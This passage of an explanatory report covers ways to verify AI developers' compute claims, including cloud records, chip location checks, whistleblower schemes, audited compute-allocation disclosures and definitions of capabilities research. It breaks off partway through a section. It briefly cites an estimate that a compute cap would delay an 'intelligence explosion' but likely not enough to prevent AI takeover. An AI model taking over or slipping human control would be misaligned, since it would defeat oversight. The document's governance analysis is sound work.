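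A provider can't see what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer opens its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware confirms what it ran without revealing the contents, could one day make these checks possible without that access. For now, a provider could attest that a customer had 20,000 H100s for six weeks and that the traffic looked like training, but not that a fifth of the work was for safety.

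One provider's records may also cover only part of a developer's compute. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, so calculating its total would require records from all four. When Google, Meta and SpaceX use their own data centres, the company making the claim also keeps the records used to check it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, which closes a loophole but doesn't make the records independent. Even an outside provider has a reason to protect a customer that pays it billions of dollars a year.

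### Knowing the customer

Usage records are of little use if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, was meant to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers.

The United States returned to the subject with an export control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies worldwide and to the combined computing power of linked data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about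 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 2,048 H800s in the usual account of V3's training would be about 2.7 times the limit.

The supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. This presumption is a useful model for checking compute claims in general, because a party gains nothing by staying silent. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company.

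However, the rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and that it supported a bill to give it the power it now claims to have. Both facts would help a challenger. The customer checks are also better at establishing who rents the chips than what the chips are used for. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, so someone will still have to check whether a given customer is really running one.

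Companies that provide only the building also hold evidence. A legal advisory published by Mondaq (2026) warns data-centre operators that they may be liable for restricted chips in a tenant's servers and advises them to find out who owns and uses the equipment.

### Detecting a run split across accounts

A developer might divide one large training run among several accounts or cloud companies so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a bank transfer to avoid a report. Their detection method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs. These companies would have to verify their customers' identities and share anonymised records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator.

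The provider first sorts the jobs. It accepts a customer's declaration that a job is training. Otherwise, it compares the job's total operations, operations per second and data rate between machines with fixed limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two as possible training, and a job below all of them as something else. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the method would miss the parts of a training run that has been split up. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

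In the second step, the software adds up each customer's training and possible training jobs for every period. It calculates one total for jobs that ran one after another, and another for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If either total passes the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, the software refers the customer to a human inspector. A developer that stayed below that speed would need longer to train such a model, and Seferis and Fist think this delay is enough because the developer would fall far behind.

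Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it, because the operations that training needs still have to happen and still count towards the limits. This reasoning is sound in principle, but they ran no experiment and report no error rates, so nobody knows how many divided runs the method would catch or how many honest customers it would flag.

There could be many false alarms. At the rate assumed earlier, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 H100s for a month. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1.4 million, which many companies can afford. A job counts as possible training if it exceeds any one limit, so a company that only serves a popular model to its customers could trigger the inspection. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms as the safer kind of error. They expect the burden to be small because few companies can afford to train a leading model,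 but their lower limit would also cover many companies that can't.

Missed runs are harder to estimate. The method adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on providers knowing when two accounts have the same owner. Seferis and Fist also say it would fail for training that needs almost no communication between sites. Researchers had already reduced this communication about 500-fold in experiments with small models. Seferis and Fist argue that for the largest models, even a thousandfold reduction would leave regular, visible traffic. They may well be right, but the experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and used only 32 chips, so their argument needs testing against newer training methods.

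### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register lists the owner and location of each chip, and its keeper updates it when a chip changes hands. It is the natural way to check an inventory claim, since an inspector can compare the list with the machines in the building and a regulator can ask what happened to chips that nobody lists. The register has to be very complete. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold chips equal to more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a register covered 99% of them, the missing 1% would still be 130,000 H100-equivalents, eight times the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

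Location verification would keep such a register accurate between inspections. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out the chip being in China. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. The method can't identify which building the chip is in, and it works only if the chip's signing key stays secret.

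The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips. The version first introduced in the Senate gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extends this to a year. The House bill would also let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

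The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Citing people familiar with the talks, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders of both chambers had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose consent it needed had agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes requires either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", which could prove weaker than the original requirement.

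Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate the chips' location from this data and network delays. On newer chips, the software can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

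The objection that chips can't be tracked looks much weaker now, but Nvidia has published no figures on how accurately its software locates chips or how well it resists tampering. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is at most about 2% of the capacity Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to install the software while installation was voluntary.

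The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why the seller shouldn't be the only one counting chips. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion of chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. He may be right, but Nvidia earned money from those sales, and an outsider can't repeat the count.

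The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a flaw in the mechanism to locate chips in sensitive government systems or disable them. Whether attackers could disable chips depends on the design. Nvidia's software can only read data and cannot switch a chip off, but under the Senate bill, officials would study ways to change how diverted chips function.

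Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or for what. The bill also deals with exports, so it would do little to test an American company's claim about its chips in Tennessee or Indiana.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A register lists only declared chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for undeclared sites with satellite images, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence, all of which governments can use without the other country's permission. The paper bases these suggestions on the literature, informal interviews and precedents such as nuclear inspectors' use of satellite images, not on trials in which anyone tried to find a hidden data centre.

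Satellites can spot cooling equipment and construction, and infrared sensors can detect heat. This has already helped at sites whose location is public. SpaceX's filings don't show exactly when each phase of its second Memphis campus began operating, but Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate that the campus still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Searching a whole country is harder, especially for small sites. On Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 145 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but a site with 5,000 draws about 7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres and factories. Wasil and colleagues accept that electricity data may reveal only large violations, and that a state could spread its chips over several smaller sites.

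Outsiders can use customs and financial records to track chips before they are installed. The non-profit C4ADS studied transactions between 2022 and 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along smuggling routes in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. At $25,000 each, that is about 500 chips. American authorities believe that chips worth billions of dollars have reached China through third parties, so the trade records seem to have exposed only a small part of the traffic. Trade records also don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

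Records of GPU imports and power use are more useful when compared with each other. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both, The Vanguard USA reports. An operator that had imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 15 megawatts to run them, so one that drew 40 megawatts would have to explain the other 25. The comparison can only catch discrepancies at sites that file the reports.

### Whistleblowers

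Employees can know things that satellite images and bills don't show, such as why the company ran a job or what managers told staff to leave out of a report. Kahn's reporting on OpenAI's 20% pledge depended on people with inside knowledge. Insiders are most useful when they can tell an investigator which records to demand.

Fear of reprisals keeps many insiders quiet. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection, secure ways to report and financial rewards. They also want inspectors to interview staff in person regularly, because a determined violator might stop employees from making contact. They model the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million.

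The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would offer the same percentages for information about illegal chip exports. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass the person who made it. The House still had to vote on the bill. It deals with export violations, so it would not reward an employee who reports that an AI company has misstated how much compute it uses for safety.

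## How would an auditor check where a company's compute went?

Chip sales, power figures and cloud bills can show roughly how many chips a company has. To find out what the chips did, somebody has to read the company's own records. In November 2026 Lifland argued for verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular, independently audited reports of how a company divides its compute. A week later Dean and Larsen described how this could work. Their plan develops ideas from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by AI Futures Project, the research group that published all three pieces.

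Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company logs every job it runs, converts its different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories, estimates how much capacity sat idle and publishes the result, which an auditor then verifies. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

### The log

Each log entry lists the job's GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user. The other details depend on the type of workload.

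| Workload | User | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Account key or login | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Account key | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training; links to research jobs it launched |
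| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model; number of tokens; transcript; links to the workloads it monitored |

Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the company doesn't keep the text they send or receive. An auditor can therefore see from the log how much compute these customers used, but not what they used it for. That would matter if a customer was doing research on the company's behalf.

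The links are useful because AI agents can start jobs themselves. A researcher may ask an agent to run an experiment, and the agent may launch fifty training jobs and several more agents to watch them. An auditor can follow the links to trace all of these to one project and sort them together. Entries can also corroborate one another. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, a customer's job and a job that screened for misuse both have 41 million tokens, as one would expect if the screening job read everything the customer sent and received.

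### From GPU-hours to shares

GPU-hours on different chips aren't comparable. Another entry in the sample log is a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 has 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, which would make the job 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.

Converting GPU-hours to H100-equivalent hours can change the share of compute that a company appears to spend on research. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 GB200s and serves its customers with 100,000 H100s. Research takes 50% of the raw GPU-hours, but 71% of the H100-equivalent hours if each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s. The ratio is partly a matter of judgement, since a new chip may be 2.5 times as fast at one job and only twice as fast at another. At a ratio of 2, the research share falls to 67%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios so that readers can at least see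 how much the results depend on them.

None of this works unless the company records the chip type when it runs the job. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page that estimates what one of its computing clusters would have cost to rent, warns that the cluster's accounting software records that a job used a GPU but not which model. The page counts 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date, but those records alone aren't enough to convert that total exactly to H100-equivalents. AI companies may have better records. Anthropic has built its own software to distribute jobs among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Such software has to identify the type of chip it assigns to each job, so the information probably exists.

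The company then sorts the jobs, partly with an AI classifier and partly by hand. Work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research even if it also makes AI safer. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are hard to classify, but they think exactly where the line is drawn matters little as long as the work left out of capabilities research can't add much to capabilities.

Idle compute is hardware that isn't in use, such as spare machines, broken machines and new racks that aren't running yet.

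Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the shares every two weeks. The report would also explain the method and the audit, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that aren't capabilities research. The company would pick these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. Dean and Larsen would first include the report in the safety framework that California's frontier AI law requires, then move it to a channel with real liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully themselves.

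Investors already get some of this information. According to UA.News, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing puts its computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. An auditor could compare that total with the log, though the total doesn't show what the compute was for.

### The example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with two hypothetical disclosures, one from a company that isn't pacing and one from a company that is.

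| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count the 2% of customer use that feeds back into training as a contribution to capabilities. Adding it to the 64% gives the 66% they report for capabilities in the version without pacing. In the paced version, they give 19% for research and 20% in total, so the 1% in the table is the difference.

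Dean and Larsen call the 2% part of the 19% for serving customers, but then the first column adds up to only 98%. Both columns add up to 100% if customer use that feeds into training is a separate category. This small inconsistency is harmless in an illustration, but in a real disclosure an auditor would have to ask whether the company had counted two points of its compute twice or left them out.

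Inference inside the company, such as running coding agents and evaluations, has no separate category. Dean and Larsen divide it into capabilities and safety work, so it presumably belongs to the two research categories. The paced company moves 46 percentage points of its compute away from capabilities, with 32 going to customers and 7 each to safeguards and other research.

Dean and Larsen propose a 15% cap, which is stricter than the one in the illustration. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

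### Checking the jobs in the log

According to Lifland, the auditor has to verify that the compute they can see went where the company claims, and that the company used no other compute.

For visible compute, the auditor needs access to the records behind the published shares. AI Futures Project suggests giving the auditor extensive access, like a privileged employee's, and help from AI systems. After an AI reads confidential code, the company can shut it down and wipe its memory, which it can't do to a human auditor.

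No human auditor could read every job, but a random sample can reveal mislabelled compute. Suppose 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work was really used for capabilities research. The auditor draws 30 jobs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. Each draw has a 90% chance of landing on correctly labelled compute, so the chance that all 30 do is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 5% of the compute is mislabelled, the chance of missing it is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

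An auditor needs a larger sample to find smaller errors reliably. To keep the chance of drawing no mislabelled jobs below 5%, the auditor needs 59 draws if 5% of the compute is mislabelled and 299 if 1% is. If 30 draws turn up no mislabelled jobs, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 10% of the compute is mislabelled.

An auditor who samples projects at random needs to weight the draws by compute. If a company has 1,000 projects and one mislabelled project uses a tenth of the compute, 30 draws have about a 3% chance of finding it when every project is equally likely to be drawn, and a 96% chance when the draws are weighted.

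Regular reports help too. If 5% stays mislabelled and the auditor draws a fresh sample of 30 jobs every two weeks, the chance of missing it three times in a row is about 1%. This assumes the auditor recognises every mislabelled job they read. An auditor who recognises only half of them has a 21% chance of missing a 10% error with 30 draws. If a whole line of research looks harmless to every reviewer, drawing more jobs won't help.

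The size of the category also matters, because the same percentage error hides more compute in a larger one. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the 11% for other research in the paced example is 110,000 of them, and a 5% error in that share would hide the use of 5,500. A 5% error in the 51% for customers would hide 25,500, so the auditor should sample customer jobs as well.

The August plan from AI Futures Project would avoid much of this sorting. It requires companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the code and results, apart from exceptions that auditors approve. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything. But companies might keep their best code out of experiments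 they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems.

### Finding work that nobody logged

An auditor who samples jobs from a company's log can't find work the company didn't log, however large the sample is. To detect missing work, the auditor needs a total for compute use from another source to compare with the log.

The total compute available in a period is the number of chips multiplied by the hours. A company with a million H100-equivalents has 336 million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks, and its logged work and idle time have to add up to that. Idle time is the easiest part to get wrong. If an auditor calculates it by subtracting the logged hours from the total, any unlogged job will count as idle time. In the example disclosure, 7% of the two-week total is 23.5 million hours, slightly more than the 21 million needed for a training run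 of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Somebody therefore has to measure idle time on the machines themselves.

The sum also assumes that the list of chips is complete. Lifland accepts this and expects nearly every pacing plan to require checking the company's chip inventory as well as its allocation. Cloud bills and other outside records can help show whether chips are missing from the list.

Even a perfect inventory leaves out work that other companies do on their own chips. For example, an outside firm could generate training data and send it to the AI company. AI Futures Project proposed in August that companies should agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on data from their customers. The November plan does allow a company to train on customer data, and it counts the compute towards capabilities. Under either proposal, an auditor would have to check where the training data came from as well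 as where the chips were.

### How much error would remain?

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong incentives to cheat. Their diagram shows five points of attack between the chips and the log, and two between the log and the public report. Broadly, the weaknesses are incomplete or false records, work on outside compute, and misclassified research. Sampling logged jobs exposes misclassification well but is much less effective against the other problems.

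Outside compute and misclassification particularly worry Dean and Larsen because neither requires a deliberate lie. If a team has to meet a target, its members may give every doubtful case the convenient label. They recommend that companies state in each report that they are doing neither. This gives an investigator a specific claim to test, though executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from the executives.

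Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit an audit's error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. In their summary of this argument, they don't specify whether this means six percentage points of all the company's compute or 6% of the reported capabilities share. If a company reports a share at the proposed 15% cap, the true share could be as high as 21% under the first reading, but only about 16% under the second. The 6% is an estimate of how well the measures should work, not an error rate from real audits.

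With an error of six percentage points, an auditor could still confirm a large change, since 20% would be easy to distinguish from 66%, even if not from 26%. Low caps are harder to verify. The August plan would leave companies about 5% of their compute for capabilities research, and if an auditor measured 5% with that error, the true share could be 11%.

The ratio matters more than the difference in points if progress depends on multiples of compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* assumes that it does when estimating the effect of a slowdown. Moving from 20% to 26% multiplies research compute by 1.3, while moving from 5% to 11% multiplies it by 2.2.

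### Does every plan to slow AI need this?

Lifland calls VCAD crucial to nearly all pacing plans less extreme than shutting off the chips. Dean and Larsen say only that nearly every approach "strongly benefits" from it, a claim that is easier to defend.

The strong version assumes that unmonitored compute is dangerous, which Lifland thinks is true even under plans that regulate safeguards without limiting compute. If a company is barred from training a larger model until it has certain safeguards, someone has to confirm that none of its data centres is training one in the meantime. This is a good argument for a full account of the company's compute, but it doesn't show that the auditor needs to know what percentage went to safety research.

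Several plans require a full account of a company's compute use but little or no sorting of jobs by purpose. For example, a deployment lag would bar a company from using a model for AI research until the model reached a certain age, perhaps nine months. To enforce it, an auditor would need a complete list of jobs and the model each one ran, and would have to recognise which jobs were AI research. The auditor would need to separate safety research from capabilities research only if the rule exempted safety research.

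Another approach is to restrict the monitored chips to inference on permitted models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that a verifier could check this by rerunning samples of the work or by using cryptographic proofs. The verifier would still need to account for undeclared computation, but would not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Lui warns against relying on this approach alone, partly because checking training directly, though harder, would allow some training to continue.

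In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that chip makers stop producing chips capable of training leading AI models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, writes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict certain operations needed for training, so even a large number of them would be of little practical use for it. The pause on training might last ten years. Companies could use the new chips without reporting how they divided them between customers and research, but a government would still have to know who had older chips and how they were being used.

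Checking whether a company has delayed the release of new models requires no compute records, because releases are public. ChinaTalk doesn't consider such delays pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the company.

By contrast, some plans depend on knowing how companies divide their compute. The think tank IFP, where Fist and Khan work, wants the government to set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If a company passed one, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff to safer activities, such as serving customers. Without allocation figures, outsiders could not tell whether the company had done so.

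Lifland gives another reason to limit research compute as well as training runs. If a rule delays only the large runs, researchers can keep finding better algorithms while they wait. These unused improvements, which he calls a "software overhang", could cause a sudden jump in capability once the runs go ahead, and other countries could steal them in the meantime. This supports VCAD as a way to make a slowdown more effective, but it doesn't show that a delay to training runs would be impossible to verify without VCAD.

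The disclosure doesn't have to be public either. Lifland says publication is desirable but less necessary than verification, so a regulator could receive the compute shares in confidence. In August, AI Futures Project thought that harsh penalties, whistleblower protections and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the share of compute going to customers, although it preferred auditors.

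### Criticism and company responses

The main objection is that companies would find ways to meet the target without slowing down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that limits on compute and other inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing and with speed limits on progress. Speed limits rely on testing the models, and testing could reveal that a company's models are improving too quickly even when its compute shares look fine. Dean and Larsen's doubts about their own basic method suggest that Leicht's concern is justified.

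The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers deployment lags, which block companies from using new models internally. Lifland and Dean answered him on the forum LessWrong under the usernames elifland and romeo. Their post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), rates compute caps as about equal to lags or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research at once and a lag has more effect in the long term. They think the choice is close enough that they would support whichever is clearly more feasible. Much of the logging would be useful for either policy, since the plan already records the chips, the time and, for inference, the model.

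Supporters also argue that a government would find it harder to abuse a compute rule than a judgement about risk. A cap applies equally to all leading companies, and AI Futures Project thinks corrupt enforcement would be easier to expose. But the same post says a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research. Whoever decides which is which has some power to favour one company over another, which reduces the advantage but does not remove it.

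Companies have given little sign that they will adopt the plan voluntarily. In August, AI Futures Project expected that they wouldn't, because publishing such information isn't in a company's competitive interest. According to Leicht, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that the company might shift more of its compute from research to inference. Leicht adds that a cynic might note that Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. An auditor couldn't check Zuckerberg's suggestion, because it doesn't commit Meta to a specific share.

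No company seems to have run a public trial of VCAD by December 2026. That month, the newsletter *AI #197* reported that OpenAI had published a measure of how well its base models predict text and proposed using it to track progress. The measure could help enforce a speed limit, but it doesn't show where the compute went. OpenAI had also agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. They could become compute auditors if OpenAI gave them its job logs and chip inventory, which they don't need for testing models.

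A trial could start before any law limits compute. AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government pilot its proposals together, especially a minimum of 5% to 20% of compute for safety research. It suggests that the government could instead test ways to verify the share of compute that serves customers, without enforcing anything yet. In either case, it wants companies and the government to choose auditors and agree on their access in advance.

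## Which work counts as capabilities research?

A company can log every job correctly and still publish a misleading figure, because someone has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents must keep capabilities research below 15% of its compute. Over two weeks, it spends 10 million H100-equivalent hours, about 3% of its compute, on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The chips, hours, code and owner are all logged correctly. If the company labels this work as safety research, it reports 13% for capabilities research and meets the cap. If the auditor thinks the work makes models more capable and counts it as capabilities research, the figure is 16% and the company has broken the cap. Sampling more jobs wouldn't resolve the disagreement, which is about how to classify a job both sides have already examined.

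Labelling work by its purpose is hard to audit, because an auditor mostly has the company's word for a project's purpose and a project can have more than one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper on pacing, uses this kind of label. It defines safety research as work that makes models less likely to cause harm, and includes interpretability, testing and evaluation. Two proposals published on 17 November 2026 try to address the problems with labelling by purpose.

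### Westover and Sheffield's definition

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a standard definition that a law or a voluntary commitment could use to limit the compute companies spend on improving AI. They call the category of work to be limited "capabilities activities" and set three requirements for it.

- *Restricting the category slows progress.* A substantial cut in compute for capabilities activities has to slow AI progress substantially.
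- *The definition survives relabelling.* The cut has to work even if companies adjust or redescribe their activities to keep them out of the category.
- *Experts agree on cases.* Reasonable experts should mostly give an activity the same label, even when they disagree about how much it really helps capabilities.

A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject it because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and informs people about what the models can do. So they exclude several kinds of work from the total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Their point about outside access is also a reason to exclude compute that serves customers.

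They don't claim to measure whether an activity will actually improve capabilities, since they think the boundaries are too fuzzy. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They also think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. Not having to classify these activities carefully saves auditors time, but a small share of a large company's compute can be enough for serious experiments. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 0.1% is 1,000 of them running around the clock.

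### Dean and Larsen's broader test

Dean and Larsen count any work that has a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, so mixed work counts too. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

Taken literally, "any" excludes very little. A test that reveals a model's weakness helps engineers fix it, and a repair to shared software helps everyone who trains models with it. Dean and Larsen don't seem to mean "any" that literally, since they define other research as work with "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and the safety part of internal inference as having no "significant" ones. A study that made training 0.5% cheaper would count under "any" but might not under "minimal" or "significant". Once a cap was in force, a company would have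 good reason to argue for the wording that suited it.

Larsen gave feedback on drafts of Westover and Sheffield's definition, so agreement between the two proposals is only modest evidence that other experts would agree.

### Five cases

The table applies the wording of both proposals to five invented cases. The entries for Westover and Sheffield follow from their exclusions for narrow work and their preference for overcounting.

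| Case | Dean and Larsen | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretability study turns out to speed up training | Capabilities | Probably outside if it looked like narrow safety work at the start |
| A team reuses an evaluation suite as a training environment | Testing can be safety work; training is capabilities | Probably the same |
| Safety staff use a coding agent | Depends on what the agent works on | Probably the same |
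| Customer conversations later become training data | Both the conversations and the training count towards capabilities | Training counts; the conversations probably do too |
| A company trains a model for a new product feature | Capabilities if the model becomes more capable | Outside if the feature is narrow |

The interpretability study is hard to label because its effect comes after the work. The company might run the study in March and find in June that the result speeds up training, after publishing about six fortnightly reports. Under Dean and Larsen's test, the company would have to predict the effect or correct the old reports. Westover and Sheffield's approach lets a reviewer label the study by the kind of work it is, which is easier but misses unexpected effects. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the speed-up was foreseeable, and so whether the study was narrow.

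The auditor should label individual jobs as well as whole projects, because the evaluation suite can be used both to test a model and to train it. Testing leaves the model unchanged, but training on the same tasks improves it, so both definitions would count the training job as capabilities research. The names in a log may not show which job is which. One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log lists code called "evals.py" and data called "rl-envs-v2", which could describe either a test or reinforcement learning. A reviewer also has to decide how to label the compute used to build the suite, especially if the team planned both uses from the start.

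The user's job title matters little when classifying a coding agent's work. An agent that writes a tool for detecting deception in models is probably doing safety work. If it speeds up the training software that every team uses, it is improving capabilities, even if a safety researcher gave the instructions. The log links agents to the jobs they start, which helps with classification, but these links don't show how useful shared code will be to other teams. Westover and Sheffield would not worry much about a few short sessions, because such sessions use so little compute.

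Dean and Larsen count customer use towards capabilities if the company trains on the conversations, trains on paraphrases of them, or does something similar. The reviewer has to decide what is similar enough. For example, engineers might read conversations to find where the model fails, then write new training examples themselves. The conversations would then have improved the next model, even though the training data contains no customer's text.

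The definitions differ most clearly over the product feature. If a company changes only the layout of its app, neither definition should count the work. If it trains a model to fill in spreadsheets, the model becomes more capable at one task. That is enough to count under Dean and Larsen's "any" wording, but Westover and Sheffield's definition could exclude it as narrow product development. A feature that lets the model work on long documents would also help the company's own research agents, so a reviewer would have to decide whether it was still narrow.

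### A simple rule or a fine one

A simple, broad rule is easy to enforce but can discourage safety research. Suppose a company spends 15% of its compute on ordinary capabilities research and 4% on safety research that also makes its models slightly better. Under a 15% cap that counts both, it has to cut four percentage points. The safety research probably does less for its products, so the company may cut all of it. Raising the cap to 19% would make room for the safety research, but the company could use that room for more capabilities research instead.

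A detailed rule protects the 4% but gives the company more room to dispute what is exempt. Every exemption frees compute for other work, and the staff who want that compute know the project much better than the reviewer does. Under a 15% cap, a dispute over three percentage points of compute involves a fifth of the permitted amount. Westover and Sheffield accept that their exclusions may be hard to apply, and suggest in that case dropping the exclusion for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both. Dropping the safety exclusion would make the rule easier to enforce, but narrow safety work would again count toward the cap.

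Dean and Larsen's preference for overcounting capabilities research makes sense for a cap meant to slow progress, since undercounting would defeat the cap's purpose. It fits less well with a pledge to spend a minimum share on safety. If OpenAI's 20% pledge had used their test, any alignment research that also made ChatGPT more useful would not have counted towards it.

Other ways of pacing AI would require classifying less research. IFP wants thresholds that apply only to kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, so a reviewer wouldn't have to classify everything else. But IFP would also encourage safer activities, including research that makes automation safer, and someone would have to decide which projects qualified.

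An auditor could also check how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, without having to decide which research counts as capabilities research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. Lower scores are better. However, the score measures only the results of the first phase of training, and companies use later phases to draw out abilities such as reasoning. OpenAI also says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so it would be hard to choose a safe limit.

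### What the boundary changes in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan considers whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

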